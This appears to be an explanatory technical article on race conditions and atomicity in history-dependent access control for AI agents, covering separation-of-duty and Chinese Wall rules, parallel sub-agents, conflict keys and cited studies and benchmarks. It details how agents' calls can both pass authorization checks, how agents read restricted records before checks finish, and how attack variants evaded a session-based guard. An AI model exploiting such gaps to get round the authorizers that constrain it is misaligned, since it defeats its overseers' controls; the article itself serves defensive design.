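# Race conditions and atomicity when an AI agent's permission depends on past actions

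## Rules that depend on past actions, and how an agent's call is checked against them

Access control is the part of computer security that limits who can perform which actions on which data. Many systems decide whether to allow a request based on facts that rarely change, such as a person's role or the owner of a file. Under a history-dependent rule, the decision depends on actions that the system has already permitted or that someone has already performed. Companies use such rules to guard against fraud and conflicts of interest. For example, whoever changes a supplier's bank details may not also release a payment to that supplier.

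AI agents, language models that call software tools to carry out a task for someone, can now do this kind of work, and several can work at once for the same person. The system may then check two calls before recording either, and allow both. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, lists keeping authorization valid across "concurrent work and delayed effects" as one of three basic challenges. Computer scientists studied the underlying problem well before such agents existed, and much of the measured evidence comes from access control research of 2015 to 2017. Designs made specifically for agents date mostly from 2026.

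### Rules that read the past

Separation of duty forbids one party to do two conflicting tasks. A company can enforce it statically, by never giving one person both roles, or dynamically, by checking what each person has already done. Gama, Ribeiro and Ferreira, in *A Scalable History-based Policy Engine*, give the example of a finance department where nobody may both request and approve payment of the same invoice. Their rule refuses an approval if the record of past events holds a payment request by the same user for that invoice. An employee can therefore hold both permissions, requesting payment of one invoice and approving another, which may be the only way for a small team to share the work.

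A Chinese Wall rule forbids someone who has seen one client's data from seeing a competitor's. *Authorization middleware for Software as a Service* (Decat, 2016) gives an example from a commercial document-processing service, where a user who has opened Bank A's documents may not open Bank B's. *Fast Distributed Evaluation of Stateful Attribute-Based Access Control Policies* (Bui, Stoller and Sharma) describes a version in which a new user may access either company's data first but is then barred from the other's.

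Usage limits cap how often someone may do something, or how much. One of Decat's examples allows a user ten films a month, and Gama and colleagues write a rule that keeps the total payments one person approves within 30 days below 50,000 euros. The history needed to check such a limit can be a running total. In *Concurrent History-based Usage Control Policies*, Martinelli, Matteucci and colleagues distinguish histories that belong to a person, to an object, or to the whole system. A film limit depends on the viewer's history, while a limit on how often anyone may share an article depends on the article's history.

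Rules about fixed roles can be checked without a record of past actions. If physicians may edit patient records and nurses may only read them, a nurse's request gets the same answer whatever requests came before it. Decat calls concurrent evaluation of such rules trivial, because the evaluation only reads data. Evaluating a history-dependent rule also writes data, and each permit can change the answer to a later request. The access control that cloud providers offer for agents today mostly concerns roles and categories of tools. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft can determine whether an agent may call a given interface, but do not determine whether a specific call is authorized for a particular task on behalf of a particular user. Rules about what the user's agents did earlier concern this second question.

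### The path of one checked call

A language model requests a tool call, and the application carries it out. In OpenAI's *function calling* guide, the application offers the model tools, receives a call from it, runs the code, and sends back the output. The application should check the call after receiving it and before running the code.

Three components are involved in checking an agent's call. The enforcement point intercepts the call and blocks it or lets it through. The authorizer decides whether to allow the call, using facts about earlier actions that it reads from the history record. OASIS (2013), the standards body behind the policy language XACML, uses the names policy enforcement point and policy decision point for the first two, and policy information point for any source of facts needed for a decision.

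Suppose that Dana works in accounts payable and that Dana's agent is about to pay supplier V. The company's rule is the one about bank details, and it applies within a payment cycle, the period between two regular payment runs. The call then takes this path:

1. The model produces a call to the payment tool, naming V and the amount.
2. The enforcement point holds the call and sends the authorizer a request with the principal (the person or organisation for whom the agent acts, here Dana), the action, the supplier and the cycle.
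3. The authorizer finds the rules that apply and reads the history record. Has Dana changed V's bank details in this cycle?
4. If the record holds such a change, the authorizer denies the request. Otherwise it permits it.
5. After a permit, the system adds an entry to the history: Dana, payment to V, this cycle.
6. The enforcement point lets the call through, and the application sends the payment instruction.

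If the check denies the request, the application returns an error to the model and sends no payment. The new entry in step 5 is needed even though Dana's payment has already passed the check, because the rule applies in both orders and a later request to change V's bank details must be checked against that payment. If a builder writes only one half of the rule, or records only one of the two actions, the two actions can still be done in the other order.

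In Decat's account, the authorizer often cannot list in advance the facts it will need, because one value determines which value it must look up next. The reading in step 3 can therefore take several separate lookups. In Gama and colleagues' system, Heimdall, the policy engine stores the current event before it returns its decision, so the stored entry shows that the request reached the authorizer but not that any money moved.

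Policy languages often express the update in step 5 as an obligation, which OASIS defines as an operation that the enforcement point should perform in conjunction with enforcing a decision. Common examples are writing a log entry and showing the user terms to accept. Decat uses an obligation to update the history in the bank rule. When a user requests a document of Bank B, the authorizer denies the request if the user's history contains Bank A. Otherwise, it permits the request with the obligation to append Bank B to the history.

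Under the XACML definition, the enforcement point performs the update. Decat argues that the access control system should do it instead, because that system can then also control concurrent requests. The language that Martinelli and colleagues use lets the rule's author place the update before, during or after the access. Updating after the access would be a poor choice for Dana's rule, because the history would not show the payment while it was in progress.

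An obligation applies only to a particular outcome, and the authorizer knows the outcome only after it has evaluated the rules. All history updates therefore come after the last history read. Decat's design uses this fixed order, but the order always leaves some time between reading the history and storing the new decision in it, called the check-to-record gap. The gap is harmless as long as each call completes the whole path before the next one starts.

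### Parallel tool calls and sub-agents

Agents often do not wait in that way. Claude, Anthropic's model, may by default put several tool calls in a single response. Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* documentation explains that the API prescribes no order for these calls, so the developer may run them one after another, all at once, or in some mixture. OpenAI's API behaves similarly. A participant in the developer forum thread *Parallel Tool-use Documentation for API models?* quotes OpenAI's guide, which says the model may call several functions in one turn unless the developer turns this off.

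Anthropic advises developers that independent, read-only operations are usually safe to run in parallel, and that tools with side effects or shared state might be better run in sequence. This advice is sound, but a history-dependent rule can connect tools that otherwise have nothing in common, such as one that edits the supplier register and one that instructs the bank. A developer who inspects only the tools' code may find no shared state, because the shared state is the principal's history. The setting that limits Claude to one call per response gives only partial protection, since it applies to only one conversation and an agent can start others.

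It does so through sub-agents, which are separate agent instances that a main agent starts for parts of a task. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents lets several sub-agents run concurrently. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* documentation, they run in the background by default, so the main agent carries on and receives the report in a later turn. A sub-agent receives its instructions and tool definitions but not the main agent's earlier conversation or tool results, unless the developer or the model chooses to start it with a copy of the current conversation. The main agent receives only the sub-agent's final message, not its intermediate calls.

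OpenAI's *Subagents* page says its coding agent Codex can also run specialised agents in parallel, though only when the user explicitly asks. In either product, a sub-agent's context may not show what another sub-agent is doing at that moment. Telling the model to respect the rule is therefore a weak safeguard. A sub-agent could follow the instruction faithfully and still take part in a violation, because another sub-agent took the other action in the forbidden pair without its knowledge. The check has to use a history that covers both sub-agents' actions.

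Keeping such a history also requires deciding who counts as the actor. Two sub-agents are separate running programs, but their authority can come from one source. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, the built-in sub-agents inherit the permission rules of the conversation that started them. According to OpenAI, Codex sub-agents inherit the user's current sandbox policy, which limits what commands can touch. If both of Dana's sub-agents act on Dana's instruction and with Dana's permissions, there are good grounds to count their actions as Dana's.

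The purpose of separation of duty, which is to prevent any one person from completing a risky transaction alone, supports the same conclusion. If each sub-agent counted as a separate party, Dana could meet the rule by starting another sub-agent. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related weakness: where agents can approve one another, "formal separation degenerates into self-approval."

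Zhou and Zhang instead treat delegated agents as principals of their own. Microsoft's guidance for cloud customers, cited in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, describes a similar separation in financial services, where one agent prepares transactions and another validates them. Separate identities help trace faults, and a second agent may catch the first one's mistakes, but adding an agent does not involve a second person. Here, "principal" means the person or organisation the agents act for, although whose history counts depends on what a given rule is meant to prevent.

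### Two examples

Supplier V has written to say that it has moved to a new bank, and one of its invoices is due. Dana asks an orchestrator, an agent that divides work among other agents, to clear everything outstanding for V. The orchestrator starts two sub-agents, and one changes V's bank details while the other releases the payment. Both tasks are legitimate, and Dana has permission for each. But the rule forbids one principal from doing both in the same payment cycle, so one task has to go to a colleague. Otherwise, one person could send the money to an account they chose.

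In the second example, an analyst at an advisory firm asks for a comparison of two competing banks, and the orchestrator sends one research sub-agent to the files of Bank A and another to the files of Bank B. Under the firm's Chinese Wall rule, the analyst may see either set of files but not both. The authorizer must therefore add every permitted read to the analyst's history, so for it the two calls are neither read-only nor independent. They look like the independent, read-only operations that developers usually run in parallel, because each sub-agent only opens documents. The damage is also hard to repair. Unlike a payment, which a bank may be able to recall, a read cannot be undone, and nobody can be sure that no information from the file has been passed on.

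### What counts as a correct result

When calls overlap, there may be no obvious fact about which came first, so a reviewer needs a standard that does not depend on one. The usual standard is serial equivalence, which database texts call serializability. Concurrent decisions are correct if they come out as they would have if the authorizer had made them one at a time, in some order. With an empty history at the start, Dana's two calls have four conceivable results:

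| Change of bank details | Payment to V | One-at-a-time order that gives this result |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Permit | Deny | The change comes first |
| Deny | Permit | The payment comes first |
| Permit | Permit | None; the rule is broken |
| Deny | Deny | None; either order would have allowed one of the tasks |

The first two rows are both correct under serial equivalence, so a company that would rather let the bank-details change go ahead has to arrange that separately. The last row breaks no rule about duties, but it fails the standard because it blocks work that the rule allows. The same standard applies to usage limits. If a user with a limit of ten films has watched nine and sends three requests at once, exactly one should succeed.

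Under the standard, the system may process any number of requests at the same time, provided that its decisions match some serial order. For access control, Decat holds that they must match every time, since a security measure does not tolerate even one incorrect decision. Bui and colleagues explain the danger with a "devious user" who deliberately sends requests for two competing companies' documents to two servers at once. The two orchestrators above create the same danger without a devious user, just by dividing a task in a sensible way.

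Zhou and Zhang describe Bounded Agents, a system that records what happened in a session so it can reject prohibited combinations of actions. Its formal guarantee assumes that the system makes admission decisions one at a time. A builder who allows parallel sub-agents has to ensure this by other means.

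## Tracing how two parallel calls both get permission

Suppose Dana's company lets its authorizer handle calls concurrently and has taken no precautions against race conditions. The two sub-agents working on supplier V send their calls 15 ms apart, and the authorizer takes 40 ms per call to go from reading the history to storing the new entry. These times are illustrative.

| Time | Change of V's bank details | Payment to V | History record |
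| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 0 ms | Authorizer looks for a payment to V, finds none | | Empty |
| 15 ms | | Authorizer looks for a change to V's bank details, finds none | Empty |
| 30 ms | Authorizer permits the change | | Empty |
| 40 ms | System stores the change | | Change |
| 45 ms | | Authorizer permits the payment | Change |
| 55 ms | | System stores the payment | Change, payment |
| 60 ms | Application updates the supplier register | | Change, payment |
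| 75 ms | | Application sends the payment instruction | Change, payment |

Each decision is correct given the history the authorizer read. The record was empty at 0 ms and at 15 ms, and the rule allows either task on an empty record. Together the decisions permit both tasks, whereas handling the calls one at a time, in either order, would permit only the first.

At 45 ms the authorizer permits the payment although the record already holds the change, because it relies on a read made 30 ms earlier. Both calls pass whenever each one reads before the other stores, regardless of which permit comes first. If the payment's read had come at 41 ms, it would have found the change, and the authorizer would have denied the payment. Storing the second entry causes no error because it adds a line and overwrites nothing. An auditor can later see the violation in the finished record, but by then the payment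 instruction has gone out.

Decat traces the same interleaving for the Chinese Wall rule, with two evaluations that both read an empty history. Peng (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, calls the failure stale authorization and reproduces it with a spending limit. Two transfers drew on different accounts of the same team, whose budget had room for only one of them. A plain check followed by the transfer let both through, and so did a setup in which the policy engine Cedar received the team's spending total as part of each request. Cedar's rule was sound, but the total could go out of date before the transfer took effect. When 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for 50, the plain check and the Cedar setup let through about 80 on average, while setups that protected the whole interval from check to effect let through exactly 50.

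### One gap before the record, another before the effect

The double permit arises in the check-to-record gap. The decision-to-effect gap is a separate one, which runs from the permit to the moment the action changes the outside system. For Dana's payment, it lasts from 45 ms until at least 75 ms, or until evening if the bank executes instructions in a daily batch. Security texts often call both problems "time of check to time of use" (TOCTOU), which can hide the difference.

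A failure in the gap between decision and effect can happen with only one agent. Suppose Dana's agent makes only the payment call, and the system reads, permits and records it without interruption. The payment instruction then waits for the evening batch. That afternoon, the finance director withdraws Dana's authority to pay V, but the bank still makes the payment in the evening, even though the history record was accurate throughout.

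A test for serial equivalence would not detect this failure, because the result is the same as if the payment had come first and the withdrawal second, which is a valid order. The gap between decision and effect therefore calls for an additional real-time requirement that the permit still hold when the action takes effect.

Agent products have had failures of this kind. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 fixed security advisories for Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code in which an approval did not cover what the product then did. In twelve, the approval did not match the action even though nothing had changed in between. In the other five, something changed after the approval, but the product still relied on it. For example, OpenClaw could run a script that someone had rewritten after the user approved it, or run a queued action after the operator had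 tightened the policy.

Some examples are hard to classify. *TOCTOU Race Conditions in Multi-Agent Systems*, a security blog post, describes one agent that issues a $4,800 refund while another freezes the same account for fraud. The refund agent checks the account at 0 ms, a fraud flag is raised at 80 ms, the refund is paid at 150 ms, and the freeze takes effect at 200 ms. If only a completed freeze blocks refunds, the refund was still permitted when it was paid, and the fraud agent acted too late. If the flag should already have blocked refunds, this is a decision-to-effect failure. A builder has to decide whether the flag or the freeze blocks refunds before deciding whether there is a race to fix.

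According to the post, a draft section of a security standard from OWASP, which publishes security guidance, covered the race between approval and execution in one workflow but not the race between two independent agents. OWASP accepted a new requirement for the race between agents.

### Which pairs of duties can race

Two conflicting tasks can race only if the second can start before the first has finished. Many separation-of-duty rules cover tasks that must run in sequence. For example, an agent needs an invoice's number to approve it, and a new invoice has no number until someone has created it, so a model cannot put both calls in one response. It can do so when changing an existing supplier's bank details and paying that supplier, because neither call needs the other's result.

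| Conflicting pair | What the second task needs from the first | Can they race? |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Create an invoice; approve it | The invoice's number | No, with the two conditions below |
| Register a new supplier; pay it | The supplier's record | No, with the same conditions |
| Change an existing supplier's bank details; pay it | Nothing | Yes |
| Open Bank A's file; open Bank B's file | Nothing | Yes |
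| Make two payments under one spending limit | Nothing | Yes |

The first condition is that the caller cannot choose or predict the identifier. If the agent assigns invoice numbers itself, it can send the calls to create and approve an invoice together. The second condition is that the history entry exists before the new invoice becomes visible. The path described earlier meets this condition because the system stores the entry before letting the call through. If a system writes its history afterwards, perhaps through a background queue, another sub-agent could find the invoice and obtain approval before the history shows who created it.

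Agent software does not necessarily order calls this way. The runtime in *Agentao* (2026) checks permissions first, then executes the permitted calls in batches. It may run independent tools in parallel, but it runs calls to the same tool instance one at a time to protect that tool's callbacks and output. Dana's two tasks use different tools, so they could overlap. The two bank files might go through a single document tool and open one at a time, but that would not help if both permission checks had finished before the batch began.

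A builder also cannot assume that a coding agent has its own transactions. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with operating systems across 116 mechanisms and found 65 missing, including transactions.

### How likely an overlap is

The odds depend heavily on how calls are spread over time. Assume again a check-to-record gap of 40 ms, and let the two calls read the history at independent random moments within the same 200 ms. Both pass if their reads are less than 40 ms apart. For a gap *g* and a period *T* at least as long, the chance is

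P = 1 − (1 − *g*/*T*)²

The formula comes from plotting the two calls' times on a square with sides of *T*, with one call on each axis. The points where the calls are at least *g* apart form two corner triangles, which fit together into a smaller square with sides of *T* − *g*. Here *g*/*T* is 0.2, so the probability that the calls don't overlap is 0.8², or 64%, and the probability that they do is 36%.

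If the same two calls fall at random within an eight-hour working day, *T* is 28.8 million ms and the chance of a double permit is about 3 in a million. A company where people did both tasks by hand, with 1,000 pairs every working day, would expect roughly two double permits in three years, so it could run a faulty authorizer for a long time without noticing. An orchestrator that starts both tasks within 200 ms makes a double permit about 130,000 times as likely for each pair, even though the rule and the authorizer are the same. After ten such pairs, the chance of at least one double permit is about 99%.

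A longer gap between the read and the record makes overlap more likely, as closer calls do, and overlap is certain once the gap is longer than the period. *Position* (2026), which urges concurrency control for multi-agent systems, argues that long model inference increases the risk of stale reads, and *CoAgent* (Lyu and Zhang, 2026) puts a single agent transaction at minutes of inference. These durations apply when the agent does the checking itself. With a separate authorizer, the model finishes reasoning before the call exists, so the gap may be only milliseconds. It grows again if the authorizer consults a model, or if a person must approve the call between the read and the record.

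### Overlaps on purpose and by accident

Such averages don't protect against someone who chooses when to send the calls. PortSwigger's *New techniques and tools for web race conditions* (2023) describes a way to send several requests in parallel within a 1 ms window, removing the random network delays that used to hide many races. With a 40 ms gap, requests that close together would almost always overlap. Shortening the gap doesn't fully solve the problem, because attackers can lengthen it with carefully crafted inputs, as Yang, Cui and colleagues observed in *Concurrency Attacks*.

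An attacker used this method to steal from Poloniex, a bitcoin exchange. The exchange's owner said in 2014 that the attacker had placed several withdrawals at practically the same instant, and the technology outlet CIO reported that the attacker took 12.3% of the exchange's funds. The withdrawals produced a negative balance, yet each went into the database as a valid entry, as both of Dana's tasks do.

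An agent can produce the same timing by accident. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, five models each had approval for two changes to a ticket, and both approvals were valid only for version 7 of the ticket. Without any interference, all five models put the two writes into one message because both looked ready to do. The first write moved the ticket to a new version, which invalidated the approval for the second, but the unprotected system still applied the second write every time.

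Agents also act before a check has finished. In *DEPUTYBENCH*, Zhao and Lin (2026) gave agents office tasks in which some records were off limits unless a condition held. An agent might fetch the payment policy and a payee's confidential bank record in parallel, before checking whether the payee had been verified. If it then found verification had failed, it could correctly refuse to pay, but it would already have opened the restricted record. Across 11 model configurations and 100 tasks, such premature reads made up 78.3% of the violations in cases where the user lacked authorization.

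Claude Code versions before 1.0.111 had a related flaw that could let a project's code run before the user had accepted the dialog asking whether to trust the project. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes this as a trust-boundary race.

Better instructions helped a lot with premature reads. When Zhao and Lin told the agents which checks to make, success on 12 tasks with restricted records rose to at least 97% for all four models tested. Such instructions would not help Dana's two sub-agents, because they cannot see each other's calls.

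### What researchers have measured in agents

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) introduced TOCTOU-Bench, the first benchmark for these timing problems in tool-using agents. Lilienthal and Hong started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment that simulates banking, Slack, travel and office work. They removed the prompt-injection tasks and those with fewer than two tool calls, which left 66. They then read each task's correct sequence of calls and labelled the task vulnerable if one call read something, such as a calendar, and a later call assumed it had not changed. By this definition, 56 of the 66 were vulnerable.

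The study tried three defences:

- Prompt rewriting rephrased the user's request to discourage risky plans. The number of vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53.
- State integrity monitoring had GPT-4o label pairs of tools as risky and halted sequences that matched. It caught 25% of the vulnerable reference sequences, but only 14% of those the agent planned itself.
- Tool fusing joined two risky calls into one operation. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average time between them from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

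With all three in place, the share of executed trajectories containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three trajectories out of 66 tasks, and the average window shrank from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. The 12% seems inconsistent with the 55 vulnerable plans, which would be 83% of the tasks. It may count only the vulnerabilities that the monitor detected, since a monitor that catches 14% of 55 plans would flag about eight, or 12% of the tasks. The shorter window is the more reliable result, though even 0.08 seconds is twice the gap in Dana's example.

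TOCTOU-Bench tests whether one agent relies on outside facts that have gone stale, but doesn't test separation of duty. Dana's sub-agents would probably look harmless under its definition, because the authorizer does the relevant read and each sub-agent may make only one call.

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source browser agents on nine constructed web pages and five real ones that changed while the agent was planning. For example, a price might rise, or an advertisement might move over the button the agent was about to click. Every agent failed on at least one type of change. Agents that selected page elements by name often handled shifting layouts, but none handled changed prices or expired codes. Warning the agents in their prompts did not measurably improve the results. Checking the page just before each action prevented every failure in the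 tests and cut the time in which a change could go unnoticed from around 10 seconds to 0.13 seconds. However, the check and the click are still separate operations, so a change between them can go unnoticed.

Two further results are closer to Dana's case. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) reports stale reads in 90 of 600 multi-agent sessions. All 90 sessions came from the only one of six scenarios in which agents read and wrote a shared workspace. The 90% rate within that scenario is weak evidence about other systems because it reflects one model and one scheduling method. The contrast with the five scenarios that had no shared state is more informative, because a history record is also shared state.

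Peng also ran 256 scripted purchasing workflows with shared budgets and stock, without a language model. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit completed an average of 71.6 workflows, of which 59 were valid. Its built-in cost guard, which checks and charges in one step, never let an agent exceed its daily limit. The violations involved the team budget and the stock, which the toolkit checked before the database applied the purchase. These are all usage limits, and none of these studies measured how often agents break a separation-of-duty rule.

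## Deciding which reads and writes must form one step

Dana's two sub-agents both got permission because the authorizer read the history for one call before it had stored the other. To prevent this, a builder has to turn some reads and writes into a single step that no conflicting call can interrupt. Putting every call through one such step would work, but a payment to supplier V would then wait for an unrelated payment to supplier W. The following procedure finds what has to go together:

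1. List the facts that the rule depends on.
2. List every action that changes one of those facts.
3. Choose a conflict key, an identifier that any two conflicting calls have in common and under which the system compares them.

Peng gives this condition a precise form. Two calls conflict if one of them writes something that the other's policy check reads. Each call therefore gets a set of keys, which must cover everything its policy check reads and everything its action reads or writes:

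policy reads ∪ action reads ∪ action writes ⊆ keys

Any two conflicting calls then share at least one key. An unnecessary key only makes some calls wait, but a missing key breaks the guarantee. Dana's two tools have no data in common, so their calls conflict because the policy check for one reads the history entry for the other.

### The procedure applied to four rules

| Rule | Facts it depends on | Actions that change them | Conflict key |
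| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Nobody both changes a supplier's bank details and pays that supplier in one cycle | This person's changes and payments for this supplier in this cycle | Changing the details; paying the supplier | Person + supplier + cycle |
| Nobody sees the files of two competing clients | The competitors whose files this analyst has opened | Opening any of those clients' files | Analyst + group of competitors |
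| Ten films per calendar month | The viewer's count for the month | Starting a film | Viewer + month |
| Less than 50,000 euros approved in any 30 days | This person's approvals in the last 30 days | Approving a payment; cancelling an approval | Person |

The key for the supplier rule leaves out the action. If a builder adds the tool's name, the change gets the key "Dana, V, change" and the payment gets "Dana, V, payment", so the system never compares them. A supplier that appears twice in the register has two identifiers and so two keys. The cycle in the key has to come from one clock, or two servers could assign calls made around midnight to different cycles. Peng's system takes the time from the trusted component that holds the policy's data and ignores any time the caller supplies. One call can also need several keys. For example, a payment run for 40 suppliers needs 40.

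For the Chinese Wall rule, the key has to name the group of competitors rather than the individual bank. If the key were the analyst plus the bank, Bank A's file and Bank B's file would have different keys, even though the rule is about that very pair. A client that competes in two markets belongs to two groups, so opening its files requires both keys. In the policy language of Martinelli and colleagues, attaching a history to each object would have the same problem, because the two files would have separate histories. Their model leaves the policy designer to handle race conditions.

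The two limits look alike but need different keys. For the calendar-month limit, the key can include the month because every film belongs to exactly one month. For the rolling 30-day limit, the key is just the person, because including the month would separate approvals on 20 March and 10 April, which fall within the same 30 days. The query that adds up the approvals applies the window instead. Peng's example of a team budget over 24 hours likewise uses the team alone as its key. That key covers the team's limit as well as its spending, since somebody may change the limit while a transfer is under way.

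Leaving an action off the list can let attacks through. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) tested a system of the same name on a public benchmark. With a complete list of prohibited pairs, such as reading confidential data and then sending something outside, the system stopped all 544 data-stealing attempts. After Muruaga removed one pair, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded. In another benchmark, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks got through because the classifier had labelled two kinds of data-exporting tool as ordinary writes. A builder who records a bank-details change as a generic "supplier update" could make the same mistake.

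### Why locks cannot repair a wrong key

A lock makes calls with the same key take turns. Suppose the company uses the agent, the supplier and the cycle as its key. Dana's first sub-agent takes the lock for "sub-agent 1, V, this cycle", and the second takes the lock for "sub-agent 2, V, this cycle". Because the keys differ, neither sub-agent waits for the other, even if the locks work perfectly. Any other method that uses this key to find conflicts has the same problem.

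The effect of the wrong key depends on where the company uses it. If the company uses it only for locking, and the authorizer still searches all of Dana's history, the authorizer can permit both calls only if they overlap in time. If the company also stores the history per agent, the authorizer permits both calls even when they come a day apart, because it searches only the payment agent's actions for the change. An ordinary test that sends one call after the other reveals the second mistake but not the first.

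An experiment with the Agent Control Protocol, a specification for controlling agents' actions, shows what happens when the history is kept per agent. The protocol gives each request a risk score that rises with repetition, and Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, calls this test Experiment 13. Groups of one, two, three and five agents all requested transfers on the same shared account. The protocol counted repetitions under a key made from the agent, the type of permission and the account. It updated the count after each decision, so each agent's requests went as follows:

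| Request by the same agent | Earlier requests counted | Risk score | Decision |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | 0 | 35 | Approve |
| 2 | 1 | 35 | Approve |
| 3 | 2 | 50 | Refer to a person |
| 4 | 3 | 70 | Deny |

In every run, each agent got two approvals before its first referral, so N agents got 2N. Five agents got ten approvals on an account where one agent would have got two. This happened without a race, because the agents took turns or, in one variant, each finished before the next began.

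Fernandez presents the result as reassuring because coordination gives the agents only linear growth and no agent can exceed its own bound. That is fair if the number of agents is hard to increase, but it offers little reassurance when a main agent can start sub-agents at will. The specification states that it does not correlate agents and leaves this to other layers. It proposes adding up denials per resource across all agents, which requires shared state and causes some false alarms in busy systems.

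The protocol's earlier version had the opposite fault. It counted each agent's requests across all tasks. In another experiment, eleven harmless reads of public data raised the score of a later, unrelated transfer from 50 to 70, so the system denied the transfer instead of sending it to a person for review. Narrowing the count to one type of permission and one resource fixed this.

That fault is consistent with Peng's finding that extra keys are safe. Using a broad key to make calls take turns adds waiting time but changes no decisions, unless the key also determines which past actions count, in which case it changes the rule. A builder can therefore make all of Dana's calls take turns, as long as the authorizer still checks only for actions concerning V.

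### Agent, session, person or organisation

The actor is usually the hardest part of a key to choose. The table shows the supplier rule with four choices of actor, assuming that each session starts new agents and that the choice also determines whose past actions count.

| Whose history counts | Dana's two sub-agents in one session | Dana's agents in two sessions | Dana's agent changes, a colleague's agent pays |
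| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| The agent's | Both permitted, wrongly | Both permitted, wrongly | Both permitted, correctly |
| The session's | One denied, correctly | Both permitted, wrongly | Both permitted, correctly |
| The delegating person's | One denied, correctly | One denied, correctly | Both permitted, correctly |
| The organisation's | One denied, correctly | One denied, correctly | One denied, wrongly |

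Muruaga's system keeps one history per session and passes it from the person to the orchestrator and on to the sub-agents, so an agent can't get a clean record by starting another sub-agent, though it can by starting another session. The system blocked 23 of the 24 attack variants Muruaga designed and admitted the one that split its actions across two sessions, which the paper lists as a known limit. A session is a sensible unit for a rule against leaking a document during one task, but a payment cycle lasts for many sessions, so the supplier rule needs a history that covers more than one. The system also compares types of action without checking which supplier they involve, so a ban on changing bank details and then paying would stop Dana from changing V's details and then paying W.

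Only using the delegating person as the key gives the right answer in all three cases, and it requires the authorizer to trace each call back to that person. Muruaga notes that an existing standard for exchanging access tokens can record the whole chain of acting parties in the token. If all agents log in through one service account and pass on nothing else, the authorizer cannot distinguish Dana from a colleague, and no choice of key will help until the company fixes that.

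For a shared budget, the right actor is the organisation or a team within it, as with the two transfers in Peng's example. A call that falls under several rules needs a key for each, such as "Dana, V, this cycle" for the supplier rule and "accounts payable" for the team's budget.

### The atomic decision boundary theorem

Once the key is right, the builder must decide how much of the call's path to include in one step. In *Atomic Decision Boundaries*, Fernandez (2026) argues that the step must contain both the decision and the resulting action, and offers a proof that a smaller step cannot guarantee correct results.

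The proof models a system as a set of states with transitions between them. Some transitions are agent actions, which the authorizer governs, and others are environment actions, which it does not. Whether an action is admissible depends on the state when it happens. An atomic system decides on an action and performs it in a single transition, while a split system uses two transitions, and environment actions may come between them.

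The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- At least one action is admissible and gets permission in some state, and some environment action can make an action inadmissible.
- The authorizer cannot prevent, delay or reorder environment actions.
- In a split system, environment actions can happen at any point between the decision and the action.
- The authorizer sees the current state and cannot predict later ones.

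A sequence of three transitions then proves the result. In Fernandez's example, an agent wants to write to a file, and the write is admissible only while the file is unlocked.

1. The authorizer finds the file unlocked and records a permit.
2. Another agent locks the file.
3. The system relies on the recorded permit and writes to the locked file.

An atomic system would have either written before the lock or refused to write after it. Every split system allows a sequence in which the write comes after the lock, so none can guarantee that its actions are admissible. A corollary extends this result to permits that a person grants after review.

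The first assumption does not require the action that gets permission and the action that becomes inadmissible to be the same action in the same state, but the proof treats them as the same. Stating this requirement explicitly fixes the small gap in the wording.

A more serious weakness is that the assumptions nearly contain the conclusion. The theorem defines a split system as one with a gap, then assumes that harmful changes can always happen in the gap and that nobody can delay them. Fernandez accepts that a lock or a database transaction around both the decision and the action solves the problem, but counts these as ways of building an atomic system. Under that definition, any fix that works is atomic, so the theorem cannot rule out any particular fix. Including locks is also awkward, because a lock works by delaying other actions, which the theorem assumes is impossible.

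The practical warnings are better supported. Checking again just before acting and giving the policy engine a fresher source of data both shorten the gap between the last read and the action, but neither closes it. A builder who has added either still needs to ask what prevents a change after that read.

The theorem's assumptions also do not fit Dana's case. In the file example, the interfering event is another agent's action, which Fernandez treats as part of the environment. But when one of Dana's sub-agents changes the bank details while the other pays, both calls go through the same authorizer, which can make either call wait.

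### Which systems the theorem counts as atomic

Fernandez classifies common authorization systems by this test. Role-based access control, the policy engines Open Policy Agent and Cedar, and Amazon's access management service count as split because they return a decision and leave the action to other software. Kubernetes, which manages software containers, counts as partially atomic because it ties its check closely to the creation of a single object, but not to quotas that several objects share. Fernandez's own Agent Control Protocol is the only system in the list that counts as fully atomic.

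The label is justified for the protocol's ledger, its record of decisions, if the specification's two conditions hold. The database must process concurrent evaluations as if they ran one at a time, and the permit and its ledger entry must succeed or fail together. With a weaker database setting, two evaluations can read the same outdated state.

Atomicity is harder to justify for anything outside the ledger. The theorem paper describes the protocol's execution token, a single-use proof of permission, as issued and consumed in the same ledger operation. The specification describes a short-lived token that the target system consumes later and that can expire unused, and the ledger has separate entries for issuing and consuming it. The specification's sample code for an agent framework requests a decision from the server and then runs the tool. If the tool sends an instruction to a bank, the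 bank's state can change between the decision and the tool call, so the combined system is split under the theorem's definition.

*CONTINUITY* (2026), a design for combining security controls on agents, describes the atomic step in its prototype's memory as a simplifying assumption and warns that a real provider may handle concurrency and partial failures differently. Santos-Grueiro assigns the final check to the service that owns the resource and requires that service to make the check within the same lock or conditional request as the write.

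### A narrower guarantee that is enough for many rules

A company usually cannot put its bank's systems and its own history record into one step. For the rule about bank details, it doesn't have to. Suppose the following hold for each conflict key:

- Only the authorizer writes the history, and it never removes an entry that still counts.
- The authorizer reads the history, decides and stores any permit as one step, and no other such step for the same key overlaps with it.
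- The enforcement point releases the call only after that step is complete.

Then the authorizer cannot permit both of Dana's calls. Their steps share a key, so one must finish before the other starts. Suppose the authorizer permits the change first. It stores the change before that step ends, so the read in the payment's step finds the change, and the rule requires a denial. The same argument works if the payment comes first.

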